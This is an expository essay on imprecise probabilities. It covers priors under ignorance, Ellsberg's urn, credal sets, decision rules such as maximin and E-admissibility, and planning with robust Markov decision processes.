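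The designer's choice of which quantity to spread probability evenly over can also change what an agent does. Suppose the designer of the machine that can run fast or slow knows only that, when it runs fast, its probability q of surviving each period is between 0.95 and 0.995. This is the same as knowing that its average lifetime is between 20 and 200 periods. Spreading probability evenly over q makes running fast worth 31.0, less than the 40 from running slowly. Spreading it evenly over the average lifetime makes running fast worth 49.3. Two designers with the same information would therefore run the machine differently if they chose different quantities.

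A seemingly harmless prior can also hide a danger. An engineer who knows only that two parameters lie between 0 and 1, and gives them independent uniform distributions, will get a probability of about 0.5% that their product exceeds 0.9. If the system fails above 0.9, failure will look unlikely, even though nothing the engineer knows rules out two values near 1. Bradley quotes two engineers, Oberkampf and Helton, who call this kind of conclusion "grossly inappropriate". Assuming independence can mislead in the same way. If two valves each fail with probability 1%, the probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 1%, by a rule that Quaeghebeur gives, but assuming independence fixes it at 0.01%.

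One reply is that some descriptions are more basic than others, so if the factory sets the length of a saw cut, probability should be spread evenly over side lengths. DiGiovanni considers a general version of this reply, which applies the principle of indifference to whatever explains everything else. He doubts that anyone can do this for something like the possible laws of physics. Applying it to the factory requires information about the saw, which an ignorant agent does not have.

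In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a more technical solution, a rule that calculates a prior from the way the data depend on the unknown quantity. The rule gives equivalent priors however the statistician describes that quantity. For a coin tossed a fixed number of times, it gives Beta(½,½). But it gives a different prior for the same coin if the plan is to toss until the tenth head, so the prior depends on the experiment as well as on what the agent knows.

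Subjective Bayesians have a better reply. They drop the principle of indifference and treat a prior as the agent's opinion, not as a neutral starting point. This avoids the cube problem, but they must then concede that no prior expresses ignorance, and they still haven't explained why the agent should hold that opinion and not a slightly different one.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument against the single-probability view concerns choices between bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

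| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | £100 | £0 | £0 | 1/3 |
| II | £0 | £100 | £0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | £100 | £0 | £100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | £0 | £100 | £100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the known chance both times. No single distribution fits this pattern if the person maximises expected utility. Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Every bet has the same two possible results, so the person should prefer whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring I to II therefore requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first requirement.

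The proof does not depend on how much the person dislikes risk. Putting a distribution over the 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow does not explain the pattern either, because only the average share of black matters for a single draw. The pattern violates the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same under I and II, and the same under III and IV, so what it pays should not affect either choice.

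A critic who wants to draw a conclusion about rationality from the proof also needs the premise that the pattern is reasonable. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people keep to it "even upon reflection". This applies Savage's own test, since he had offered his axioms as maxims that a person would want to follow after thinking about them. An agent that judged each bet by the worst possible mixture would also choose bets I and IV.

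Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think the pattern is a mistake with an understandable cause. Outside laboratories, people who offer bets on unknown odds often know more than their customers or can influence the result. Someone who suspects the organiser of removing black balls when people bet on black, and yellow balls when they bet on yellow, is right to choose I and IV. Ordinary probability can represent this suspicion by letting b differ between bets, which removes the contradiction. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people carry this suspicion into experiments where nobody can rig the urn, and that the pattern leads to absurd behaviour over time, such as refusing free information.

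Critics' best evidence that ambiguity aversion is an error comes from an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, which also tested whether people could work out the overall odds of a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. Among people who treated such a lottery as equal to its overall odds, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This makes it hard to defend ambiguity aversion by appealing to how common it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other experiments in which it was rarer than researchers usually suppose. But Halevy's result does not prove that ambiguity aversion is an error, because some people may dislike uncertainty about odds in both settings even if they can calculate the overall odds correctly.

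Another reply is that someone who dislikes not knowing the share of black balls can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then half of 60/90, or 1/3, whatever the mixture, the same as for a bet on red. Gilboa and Marinacci discuss this reply for a similar urn and accept that it is tempting, but they point out that it depends on a symmetry between the colours. Someone who does not know whether the world will warm by at least 4 degrees in ten years has no symmetric alternative to pair with that event in a coin toss. The person also cannot use 50% for every such question, since warming of at least 4 degrees and warming of at least 5 degrees cannot both have a probability of 50% unless nothing in between is possible. They write that in most real problems people have too much information to apply the principle of indifference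 and too little to single out one distribution.

Someone who finds Ellsberg's pattern reasonable can still keep a single distribution. Suppose an agent treats all 61 mixtures as equally likely and judges each bet by its average chance of winning across the fifth of mixtures that are worst for that bet, which is CVaR at α = 0.8. Bet I scores 0.33 and bet II about 0.06, while bet IV scores 0.67 and bet III about 0.40. The agent therefore chooses I and IV using one distribution, which is possible because it does not maximise expected utility. Ellsberg's pattern rules out combining one distribution with expected utility, but it is much weaker evidence that one distribution misdescribes what people know.

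### Precision without grounds

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, because nothing the friend knows could favour that number over its neighbours. DiGiovanni makes a more general argument from arbitrariness, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's beliefs should be no more definite than its evidence and its principles of reasoning support.
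2. On many questions, the evidence and principles do not favour any one distribution over its near neighbours.
3. So on those questions the agent should not have a single distribution.

DiGiovanni uses "belief" to mean a judgement of how plausible something is, which the agent then uses to make decisions. Betting odds are decisions, so an argument that an agent needs consistent prices does not bear on the first premise. Some defenders of precise probabilities answer that precision is an ideal, which people fall short of because they cannot think hard enough. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that it is the wrong ideal, and that someone with a definite probability for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". On Kaplan's view, unlimited thinking would not help an agent whose evidence was poor.

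Raising the prize on a bet can distinguish this kind of indecision from a probability of exactly 0.5. One bet might pay £100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another might pay £100 if a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard, a proposition from *The Dispositional Account of Credence*. Someone exactly indifferent between them will prefer whichever bet has its prize raised by £1. If someone still has no preference whichever prize is raised, no single probability describes their attitude. DiGiovanni expects a small change in evidence to leave such indecision in place too. Someone who cannot say whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe will probably still be unable to say after a letter in favour of a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. A defender of single probabilities can answer that people also fail to notice small differences in weight between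 parcels, though each parcel has a definite weight.

The most common reply is that the arbitrariness is harmless. One of Clifton's readers points out that hardly any decision depends on whether the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.50496847. That is true of rain, but small differences can compound. If a plan needs five steps to succeed, and the probability of each, given the ones before it, is between 0.4 and 0.6, then the plan's probability of success is between about 1% and 7.8%.

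Defenders also say that data will correct a poor prior, but Quaeghebeur's example of a cheap blood test shows a case where they cannot. The test cannot tell blood group A from B. In a sample of eight people, two have group O, one has AB and five have either A or B. A doctor has to choose one of two treatments for patients of unknown blood group. If all five are A, the treatments have average effectiveness of 0.425 and 0.4875. If all five are B, the figures are reversed, and if the five divide evenly, the treatments are equally effective. The choice therefore depends on the doctor's prior about the division between A and B, and a thousand more results from the same test would not help. The Bayesian can still answer that the doctor has to choose something, that the wrong choice lowers average effectiveness by at most 0.0625, and that a doctor with outside information about blood groups should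 use it.

A different reply accepts that several priors are reasonable and denies that this is a problem. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga distinguishes the claim that a rational agent must have precise probabilities from the stronger claim that the evidence permits only one set of them. If only the weaker claim is true, an agent may pick any prior the evidence permits. Gilboa and Marinacci ask why an agent should base important decisions on a prior it knows it picked arbitrarily. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable, but they reject the alternatives.

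Critics face the same difficulty, because the evidence does not determine the two endpoints of a range of probabilities either. DiGiovanni concedes this but answers that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. This is a fair point about describing evidence, but it is less convincing about decisions. An agent that acts only when its lowest probability exceeds 0.4 is as sensitive to the lower endpoint as an agent with a single probability is to that probability.

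An agent could also average the distributions in the range, giving more weight to those that seem more plausible. DiGiovanni replies that the agent often has no better grounds for the weights than it had for the original probabilities. Others point to skilled geopolitical forecasters, whose precise probabilities do better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that precise numbers can be informative in such forecasts, but thinks this is weak evidence about how precise anyone should be on unfamiliar questions.

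### Arriving at a prior in practice

Gilboa and Marinacci illustrate the practical complaint with John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure, who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. This is a common medical question with plenty of data behind it, yet in May 2010 the answers for John were 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%, and those for Lisa ranged from 11% to 27%. John could average his five answers and get 36%. But the two sites that gave him 25% both gave Lisa 11%, so they may share a formula. If he counts them as one, the average becomes 39%.

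The difficulty grows with the number of things the prior must cover. Statisticians usually need a prior over a few parameters, and can often base it on earlier, similar problems. Gilboa and Marinacci complain that economists often assume a prior over states that describe everything relevant from the beginning of time, which leaves no earlier observations to base it on. The task is easier for a heating controller with three unknown settings than for a general-purpose robot, whose designer is closer to the economists' position and may not even be able to list a set of models that includes the true one.

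The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from its elicitation, the process of getting someone to state it. If an expert has a precise belief but can only report "between 30% and 40%", the range reflects an imperfect measurement, and better questions might narrow it. The argument for representing ignorance with sets of probabilities depends on there being beliefs that would remain imprecise however good the questions were.

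Designers usually deal with this by solving the problem under several priors and comparing the results. If the same policy is best under all of them, the choice among them does not matter. For the machine with a survival probability between 0.95 and 0.995, running slowly is best under one even spread and running fast is best under the other, so the designer needs either a reason to prefer one prior or a rule for acting on both.

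## Sets of probabilities and the rules for deciding with them

When several priors seem reasonable but lead to different policies, a designer can let the agent keep them all and represent its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. Learning with such a set is fairly simple, but deciding with it is harder, because the best option may depend on which distribution is used.

### Credal sets

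Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 0.3 and 0.6 and has no grounds for a narrower range. The forecaster's credal set contains every distribution that gives rain a probability in that range. Credal sets are usually closed, which means they include their boundaries (here 0.3 and 0.6), and convex, which means they include every weighted average of their members.

A set of distributions gives a payoff a range of expected values. For a payoff f that depends on the outcome x, Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, defines the lower and upper expectations over a credal set M, written here as L and U:

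L(f) = min { Σₓ p(x) f(x) : p in M }

U(f) = max { Σₓ p(x) f(x) : p in M }

If the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, a ticket that pays 10 if it rains has a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 6. The lower and upper probabilities of rain are the lower and upper expectations of a ticket that pays 1. Because an expectation is linear in the probabilities, its minimum and maximum lie at corners of the set, and a linear program can find them quickly. The lower expectations of all possible payoffs determine the set, so an agent can store either the set or those expectations, whichever is more convenient.

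Ranges for single events hold less information than the set of probabilities they come from. An engineer might know only that a pump is at least as likely to leak as to jam, and that it can't do both. The probability of a leak can then be anything from 0 to 1, and that of a jam anything from 0 to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.2 for a leak and 0.4 for a jam fit both ranges, but they make a jam more likely than a leak, which the engineer knows is false.

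To learn from data, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and drops any that gave the data zero probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and each update it. If a barometer reading is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, the member at 0.3 moves to 0.46 and the member at 0.6 moves to 0.75. (Updating can also widen a range, which causes trouble for plans made in advance.)

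Convexity is a substantive assumption because it requires a set of probabilities to include every weighted average of its members. Suppose two engineers agree that two valves fail independently, but one gives each valve a 1/3 probability of failing and the other gives 2/3. Their probabilities that both fail are 1/9 and 4/9. Averaging the two distributions equally gives each valve a 1/2 probability of failing, but gives a 5/18 probability that both fail. Independence would require 1/4, so the valves are not independent under the average, although both engineers believe they are. Adding such averages to a set never changes its lower and upper expectations, so many users accept them for convenience. Levi defended convexity on principle, as a way to represent unresolved conflict between opinions.

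### Prices or suspended judgement

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as prices. The lower expectation is the most the agent will pay for a gamble, and the upper expectation is the least it will accept to sell it. The forecaster will pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and will sell one for 60p or more. At 45p the forecaster will neither buy nor sell. An agent with a single probability cannot refuse both, because if buying has an expected value of e, selling at the same price has an expected value of −e, and at least one of these is not negative.

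De Finetti's test for consistency still applies. If the Dutch-book prices of 60p for a rain ticket and 50p for a dry-day ticket are read as lower probabilities, rain must have a probability of at least 0.6 and a dry day at least 0.5, which no distribution satisfies. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that the credal set is empty exactly when the prices allow a sure loss. A milder fault is to state a price lower than the agent's other prices imply. Selling a rain ticket for 60p amounts to paying 40p for a dry-day ticket, so a forecaster who would sell at that price but offers only 35p for a dry-day ticket has overlooked a consequence of the first price, and the theory raises the 35p to 40p.

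Levi bases his interpretation on judgement instead of trade. He writes that the set contains the probability functions that are permissible for assessing expected utilities. They are not guesses at a true opinion hidden inside the agent. The forecaster suspends judgement between 0.3 and 0.6. One rough measure of this suspension, which the Encyclopedia discusses, is 1 minus the lower probability of rain minus the lower probability of no rain. For the forecaster it is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, and for any single distribution it is zero. It does not measure how little evidence there is, because someone who hears two reliable witnesses contradict each other can end up with a wider range than someone who hears no witnesses but already had a firm opinion.

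### How data narrow a set

A set that contains every Beta prior learns nothing useful from coin tosses, as Lassiter showed. The imprecise Beta model avoids this by restricting the set. It contains only the priors Beta(a, b) whose parameters add up to a fixed number s. After k heads in n tosses, each member gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to (k + a) / (n + s). Since a can be anything between 0 and s, the probability lies in the range

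[ k / (n + s), (k + s) / (n + s) ]

whose width is s / (n + s). The table gives some examples.

| Data | Range with s = 1 | Range with s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tosses | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 head in 1 toss | [0.50, 1] | [0.33, 1] |
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | [0.60, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.83] |
| 250 heads in 500 tosses | [0.499, 0.501] | [0.498, 0.502] |

The agent starts with no opinion about the next toss and ends with an almost precise one. The two coins, which would both get a single probability of 50%, now have different ranges, [0, 1] and [0.498, 0.502].

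The same model works for more than two outcomes, with Dirichlet distributions in place of Beta distributions. Walley (1996) introduced it with a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however many colours the statistician thinks are possible. A single flat prior gives 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "other", 0.22 if they are the three colours seen so far, and 0.125 if the statistician allows for ten colours. The model therefore solves the problem of how to divide up the possibilities, at least for categories like these.

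The designer still has to choose s, the number of observations needed to halve the width of the initial range. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests 1 or 2. If s is close to 0, a single head makes the agent almost certain that the coin always lands heads, and if s is enormous, the agent barely learns. To support s = 1, Bernard considers whether the true success rate is at most one half after eight successes in ten trials. Standard significance tests give values from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on when the experimenter had planned to stop and how the test treats ties. The posterior probabilities from several popular "objective" priors fall in the same range. The imprecise model with s = 1 gives exactly that range, so it includes the results of all these methods.

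Fixing s does introduce an opinion about the coin. With s = 2, no member of the set gives more than a 1/3 probability that the first two tosses will differ, and the member that gives 1/3 is the flat prior Beta(1,1). Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have no reason to rule out 1/2, which is the correct probability for a fair coin. Lassiter is therefore right to object that using a small set assumes some knowledge. According to the Encyclopedia, Walley replies that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, and that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable ones. The model is best understood as combining ignorance about the next toss with an assumption about how fast to learn.

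### Maximin and Ellsberg's pattern

The best-known rule for choosing with a credal set is maximin, which picks the option with the highest lower expectation. In Ellsberg's urn, where black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectations of the four £100 bets are:

| Bet | Wins on | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | red | £33.33 |
| II | black | £0 |
| III | red or yellow | £33.33 |
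| IV | black or yellow | £66.67 |

Maximin therefore chooses I over II and IV over III, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Any range for the probability of black that extends to both sides of 1/3, even 0.32 to 0.35, gives the same choices, so the agent doesn't have to consider an urn with no black balls.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, did for maximin what Savage had done for expected utility. They consider acts that give the agent a lottery over prizes in each state of the world. A mixture of two acts uses a device with known odds to decide which act's lottery the agent gets. They state six axioms:

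1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
2. The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h, for any act h that gives the same result in every state (certainty-independence).
3. If the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse (continuity).
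4. If f gives a result at least as good as g in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g (monotonicity).
5. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if, for some utility scale and some closed, convex set of distributions, it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. If it also satisfies the sixth axiom, the set is unique.

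The second axiom departs from the standard theory, which requires the same independence for every act h. Suppose an agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and someone mixes each of them half and half with a bet on yellow. The mixtures have half the chances of winning of bets III and IV. Full independence would require the agent to prefer the first mixture, and so to prefer III to IV. But mixing in a bet on yellow improves the bet on black more than the bet on red, because yellow and black hedge each other, as they do when someone tosses a coin to choose between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler limit independence to constant acts because these cannot hedge anything. They also argue that people find it easier to imagine a mixture with a constant act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

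The theorem answers the objection that maximin is arbitrary, but it derives the set from the agent's choices, not from its evidence. An agent that thinks all 61 mixtures of black and yellow are possible, but is only mildly cautious, will behave as if its set were smaller. The set in the theorem may therefore reflect both what the agent knows and how cautious it is. The first axiom also requires complete preferences, which critics consider one of Savage's hardest assumptions to defend. Levi and Walley would both reject that assumption.

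### One choice under several rules

An agent that rejects complete preferences needs another rule. Suppose the forecaster, whose probability of rain p lies in [0.3, 0.6], must take one of three options. A pays 10 if it rains, B pays 10 if it does not, and C pays 4.5 for certain. Four rules are common:

- Maximin picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.
- Minimax regret finds how far each option falls short of the best option under each distribution, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
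- E-admissibility, which is Levi's rule, allows any option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, rules out an option only if some one rival has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

The expected payoffs are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B and 4.5 for C. Both the lowest payoff and the largest regret occur at an end of the range, so the first two rules need only these figures:

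| Option | Expected payoff at p = 0.3 | Expected payoff at p = 0.6 | Regret at p = 0.3 | Regret at p = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The lowest payoffs for A, B and C are 3, 4 and 4.5, so maximin picks C. Their largest regrets are 4, 2 and 2.5, so minimax regret picks B.

The other two rules use the whole range. B has the highest expected payoff when p is below 0.5, and A has the highest when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.5 both are worth 5, which is still more than C. No distribution makes C the best option, so E-admissibility allows only A and B. Maximality compares the options in pairs. C beats A when p is below 0.45 and beats B when p is above 0.55, and the range includes both cases, so neither A nor B beats C throughout. A and B also each beat both of the other options somewhere in the range, so maximality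 allows all three.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses an example with the same structure to show that E-admissibility cannot work by comparing options two at a time. C would be allowed if the forecaster had to choose only between A and C, or only between B and C. It fails only when A and B are both available, because at every probability in the range at least one of them has a higher expected utility than C.

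Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, and so is every maximin choice. But a maximin choice need not be E-admissible, as C shows. A still more permissive rule, interval dominance, rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below some rival's lower expectation. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The second is worse for every probability below 0.75, yet interval dominance keeps it because the ranges of the two expected payoffs overlap. Interval dominance is faster to apply, since 100 options require 200 lower and upper expectations, while maximality can require 9,900. A planner can therefore use it first to discard the worst options.

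More information can lead the rules to the same choice. If the forecaster learned that the chance of rain was at most 0.45, B would have a higher expected payoff than A and C under every remaining distribution, so all the rules would select B.

### Is any rule the right one?

Defenders of a single distribution have one standard rule, maximising expected utility. In the rain example, defenders of credal sets can reach at least three different verdicts from the same beliefs. Critics conclude that a credal set does not tell an agent what to do without an added rule, which the set itself does not justify.

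Schervish and colleagues point out that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if a rival has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and that all three reduce to expected utility when the set has one member. None of them exposes an agent to a Dutch book either, provided the agent accepts a gamble only when its rule ranks it strictly above not betting. If several gambles together lose money in every state, their total has a negative expected value under any distribution in the set, so at least one of them has a negative expected value under that distribution. None of the three rules would rank that gamble strictly above not betting, so the agent would not accept them all. The agent therefore cannot choose among the three rules by asking which ones avoid a sure loss, and it does not have to give up its set of distributions to avoid one.

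Other arguments do separate the rules. An agent that can toss a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected payoff of 5 whether or not it rains, which is better than C's 4.5. In Wald's terms, C is inadmissible once the agent may randomise. Troffaes uses this kind of argument against maximality, with an example where a certain 2.35 is maximal even though a 20–80 lottery over two other options has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the example's coin lands. If every such lottery is available and the credal set is closed, maximality and E-admissibility allow the same options. In the rain example, allowing randomisation also changes the maximin choice from C to the coin toss, so much of the disagreement there depends on forbidding the agent to randomise. However, an agent that uses maximin may regret the toss after the coin lands, since it would then hold A or B and would prefer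 C to either.

A different weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. If we add an option D, which pays 15 if it rains and loses 5 if it does not, its expected payoff is 1 at p = 0.3 and 7 at p = 0.6. The best available payoff at p = 0.6 is now 7 instead of 6, so B's largest regret rises to 3. C's stays at 2.5, so the rule switches from B to C, even though it does not choose D, whose largest regret is 6. Some people find this unacceptable, while others think regret should depend on which options were available.

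Troffaes concludes that the choice of rule depends on what the decision-maker wants from it and how much computation is available. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but it means the objection is partly right. The single-probability view has an advantage here as long as its defenders keep to expected utility. If they add CVaR or another measure of caution, they too have to choose a rule that the posterior does not determine.

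### Too much caution, or too little guidance

Critics also object to what the rules recommend when the set is wide. Maximin judges every option by its worst case, and with a wide enough set, the worst case of every uncertain option is very bad. In the earlier example, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.55 each period or try an action that yields 1 with an unknown probability. With a flat prior, it tries the action if it has two periods left. Under the imprecise Beta model, some members of the set put the probability of success arbitrarily close to zero, so each trial loses almost 0.55 in expectation compared with the safe reward. Taking the safe reward every period therefore has the highest lower expectation, even with a million periods left. An agent using maximin never tries the action, so it never gets the data that would narrow its set.

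One reply is that the designer caused this by including priors under which success is almost impossible. Bernard notes that Walley's 1991 versions of the model let the designer set bounds that keep the priors' starting estimates away from 0 and 1. With such bounds, every prior in the set gives a non-negligible probability to the action being better than the safe one, and an agent with enough periods left will test it. Another reply is that the decision rule is at fault. Over ten periods, always playing safe could leave the agent up to 4.5 worse off than the best policy would, while one failed trial loses 0.55, so an agent using minimax regret would experiment.

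Maximin over the credal set differs from an older version of maximin, which looks at the worst outcome and ignores probabilities. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, object that using the older version when partial information about probabilities is available means willingly ignoring that information. If C paid only 1, the older version would still select it, because A and B might pay nothing. Maximin over the credal set would select B, whose lower expectation is 4.

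E-admissibility and maximality avoid excess caution, but they may leave the agent with several options and no way to choose. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this paralysis and thinks it reveals a flaw in the underlying theory of belief. The Encyclopedia answers that the theory set out to represent incomparable options. If the evidence favours neither A nor B, a rule should not rank one above the other. This works as a defence of the beliefs, but a robot still has to act. Under a permissive rule, it can at least treat either choice as defensible, and its designer can see where more information would help.

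Levi's own answer was to add a second step, in which the agent chooses among the E-admissible options by some other standard, such as security. If security means the lower expectation, A has 3 and B has 4, so the forecaster takes B. Maximin would have taken C, but here the first step has already removed it. Another method scores each option by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations. B scores 7 − 3w, where w is the weight on the lower expectation, and it beats C unless w is more than 5/6. The designer then has to choose w as well as the set of probabilities. Unlike a prior, w describes how cautious the agent should be, which a designer can reasonably decide without knowing anything about the weather.

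The limits of the set can matter as much as the decision rule. If the forecaster's upper limit for rain were 0.54 instead of 0.6, B's lower expectation would be 4.6, and maximin would rank B above the certain 4.5.

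## Planning when transition probabilities are known only within a set

Credal sets entered planning through the robust MDP, in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set. Satia and Lave published the first paper on such models in 1973, and many current methods build on 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications in medicine, hospital management, production planning and energy systems.

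A robust MDP has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary MDP, but a set M of possible transition tables instead of one. Each table P in M gives an ordinary MDP, so a robust MDP amounts to a set of MDPs. If R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under table P, the usual aim is to find the policy that achieves

max over π of min { R(π, P) : P in M }

This is maximin, with policies as the options. Researchers often describe it as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the table of transition probabilities that is worst for that policy. Engineers who need safety guarantees often replace the return with the probability of meeting a specification, such as reaching a charging point without entering a stairwell.

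### The worst case depends on what the agent wants

The most common kind of robust MDP is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a range. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to state A with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to state B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and B's is at most 0.4, A's must be at least 0.6, even though its range starts at 0.5.

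Suppose that reaching A is worth 10 and reaching B is worth 2. In the worst case, B has the highest probability in its range, so the action is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the two values are swapped, A has the highest probability in its range in the worst case, and the action is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

The set is the same in both cases, but its worst member differs because it depends on the values of the next states, which depend on what the agent will do later. A designer therefore generally cannot choose pessimistic probabilities in advance and solve an ordinary MDP. The machine that can run fast or slow is an exception. If its probability of surviving each period of fast running is between 0.97 and 0.99, the lower figure is worse under any policy that ever runs it fast. A robust agent plans for 0.97 and runs the machine slowly.

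### Computing a robust policy

The robust Bellman equation puts this minimisation inside the usual planning calculation. If M(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over next states after action a in state s, the best guaranteed value of state s is

V(s) = maxₐ min { Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] : p in M(s, a) }

The minimum is a lower expectation over a credal set. Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

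1. Set V(s) to zero for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in M(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value, using the current V for the next states.
3. Replace V(s) with the highest of these worst-case values among the actions available in s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ), which guarantees that every value is within ε of the correct one.
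5. In each state, choose the action with the highest worst-case value.

For an interval MDP, step 2 requires little more than sorting the next states by value. The program gives every next state its minimum probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the least valuable state and raising each to its maximum until none is left. In the example, the minimum probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3. When B is the worse state, it receives 0.2 of this and A receives the other 0.1.

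Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Grand-Clément bounds the number of rounds at roughly log(d / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ), where d is the largest change in the first round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the method needs at most 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and at most 922 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10, and the resulting policy's guaranteed return is within 0.18 of the best possible.

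Most methods also assume that all the models agree about which transitions are possible. This matters because allowing a probability of zero can change the result. If a robot gets through a sticky door with a probability of at least 0.001 per attempt, it will eventually get through if it keeps trying. If the range includes zero, the robot may never get through, so its guaranteed probability of doing so is zero.

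### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This gives the right answer if the set contains every combination of those separate choices, an assumption called rectangularity because in a rectangle, unlike a circle, the choice of x doesn't limit the choice of y.

The rectangularity assumption fails when one unknown affects several states. Suppose a drone earns 100 for flying to an island and back, and an unknown steady wind helps it in one direction and hinders it in the other. It completes the outward leg with probability p and the return leg with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of a round trip is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.16, so the trip has an expected value of at least 16. A rectangular model allows the probability to be 0.2 on both legs, which would require the wind to oppose the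 drone in both directions, and so puts the worst-case expected value at 0.04 × 100 = 4. If the drone could earn a certain 10 by staying at home, a planner using this model would keep it there, even though flying has a higher expected value under every possible wind.

Assuming rectangularity therefore makes the plan more cautious than the engineers' knowledge justifies. The assumption is more reasonable when they estimate the probabilities for each state and action from separate data, because the errors in those estimates are then independent.

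Planners accept the extra caution because rectangularity makes the problem much easier. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the permitted distributions and its rewards are the agent's losses. Nature can minimise the agent's return one state at a time, just as an ordinary agent maximises it. The same separation helps to keep plans consistent over time. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state only if the set is rectangular, at least after adding all the weighted averages of its members.

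Some non-rectangular sets still keep much of the convenience of rectangular ones if the reward depends only on the current state and action. One approach lets transition probabilities in many states depend on a few shared factors, much as both legs of the drone's flight depend on the wind.

### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for many problems that have no known ones. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to determine whether a traveller on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return home.

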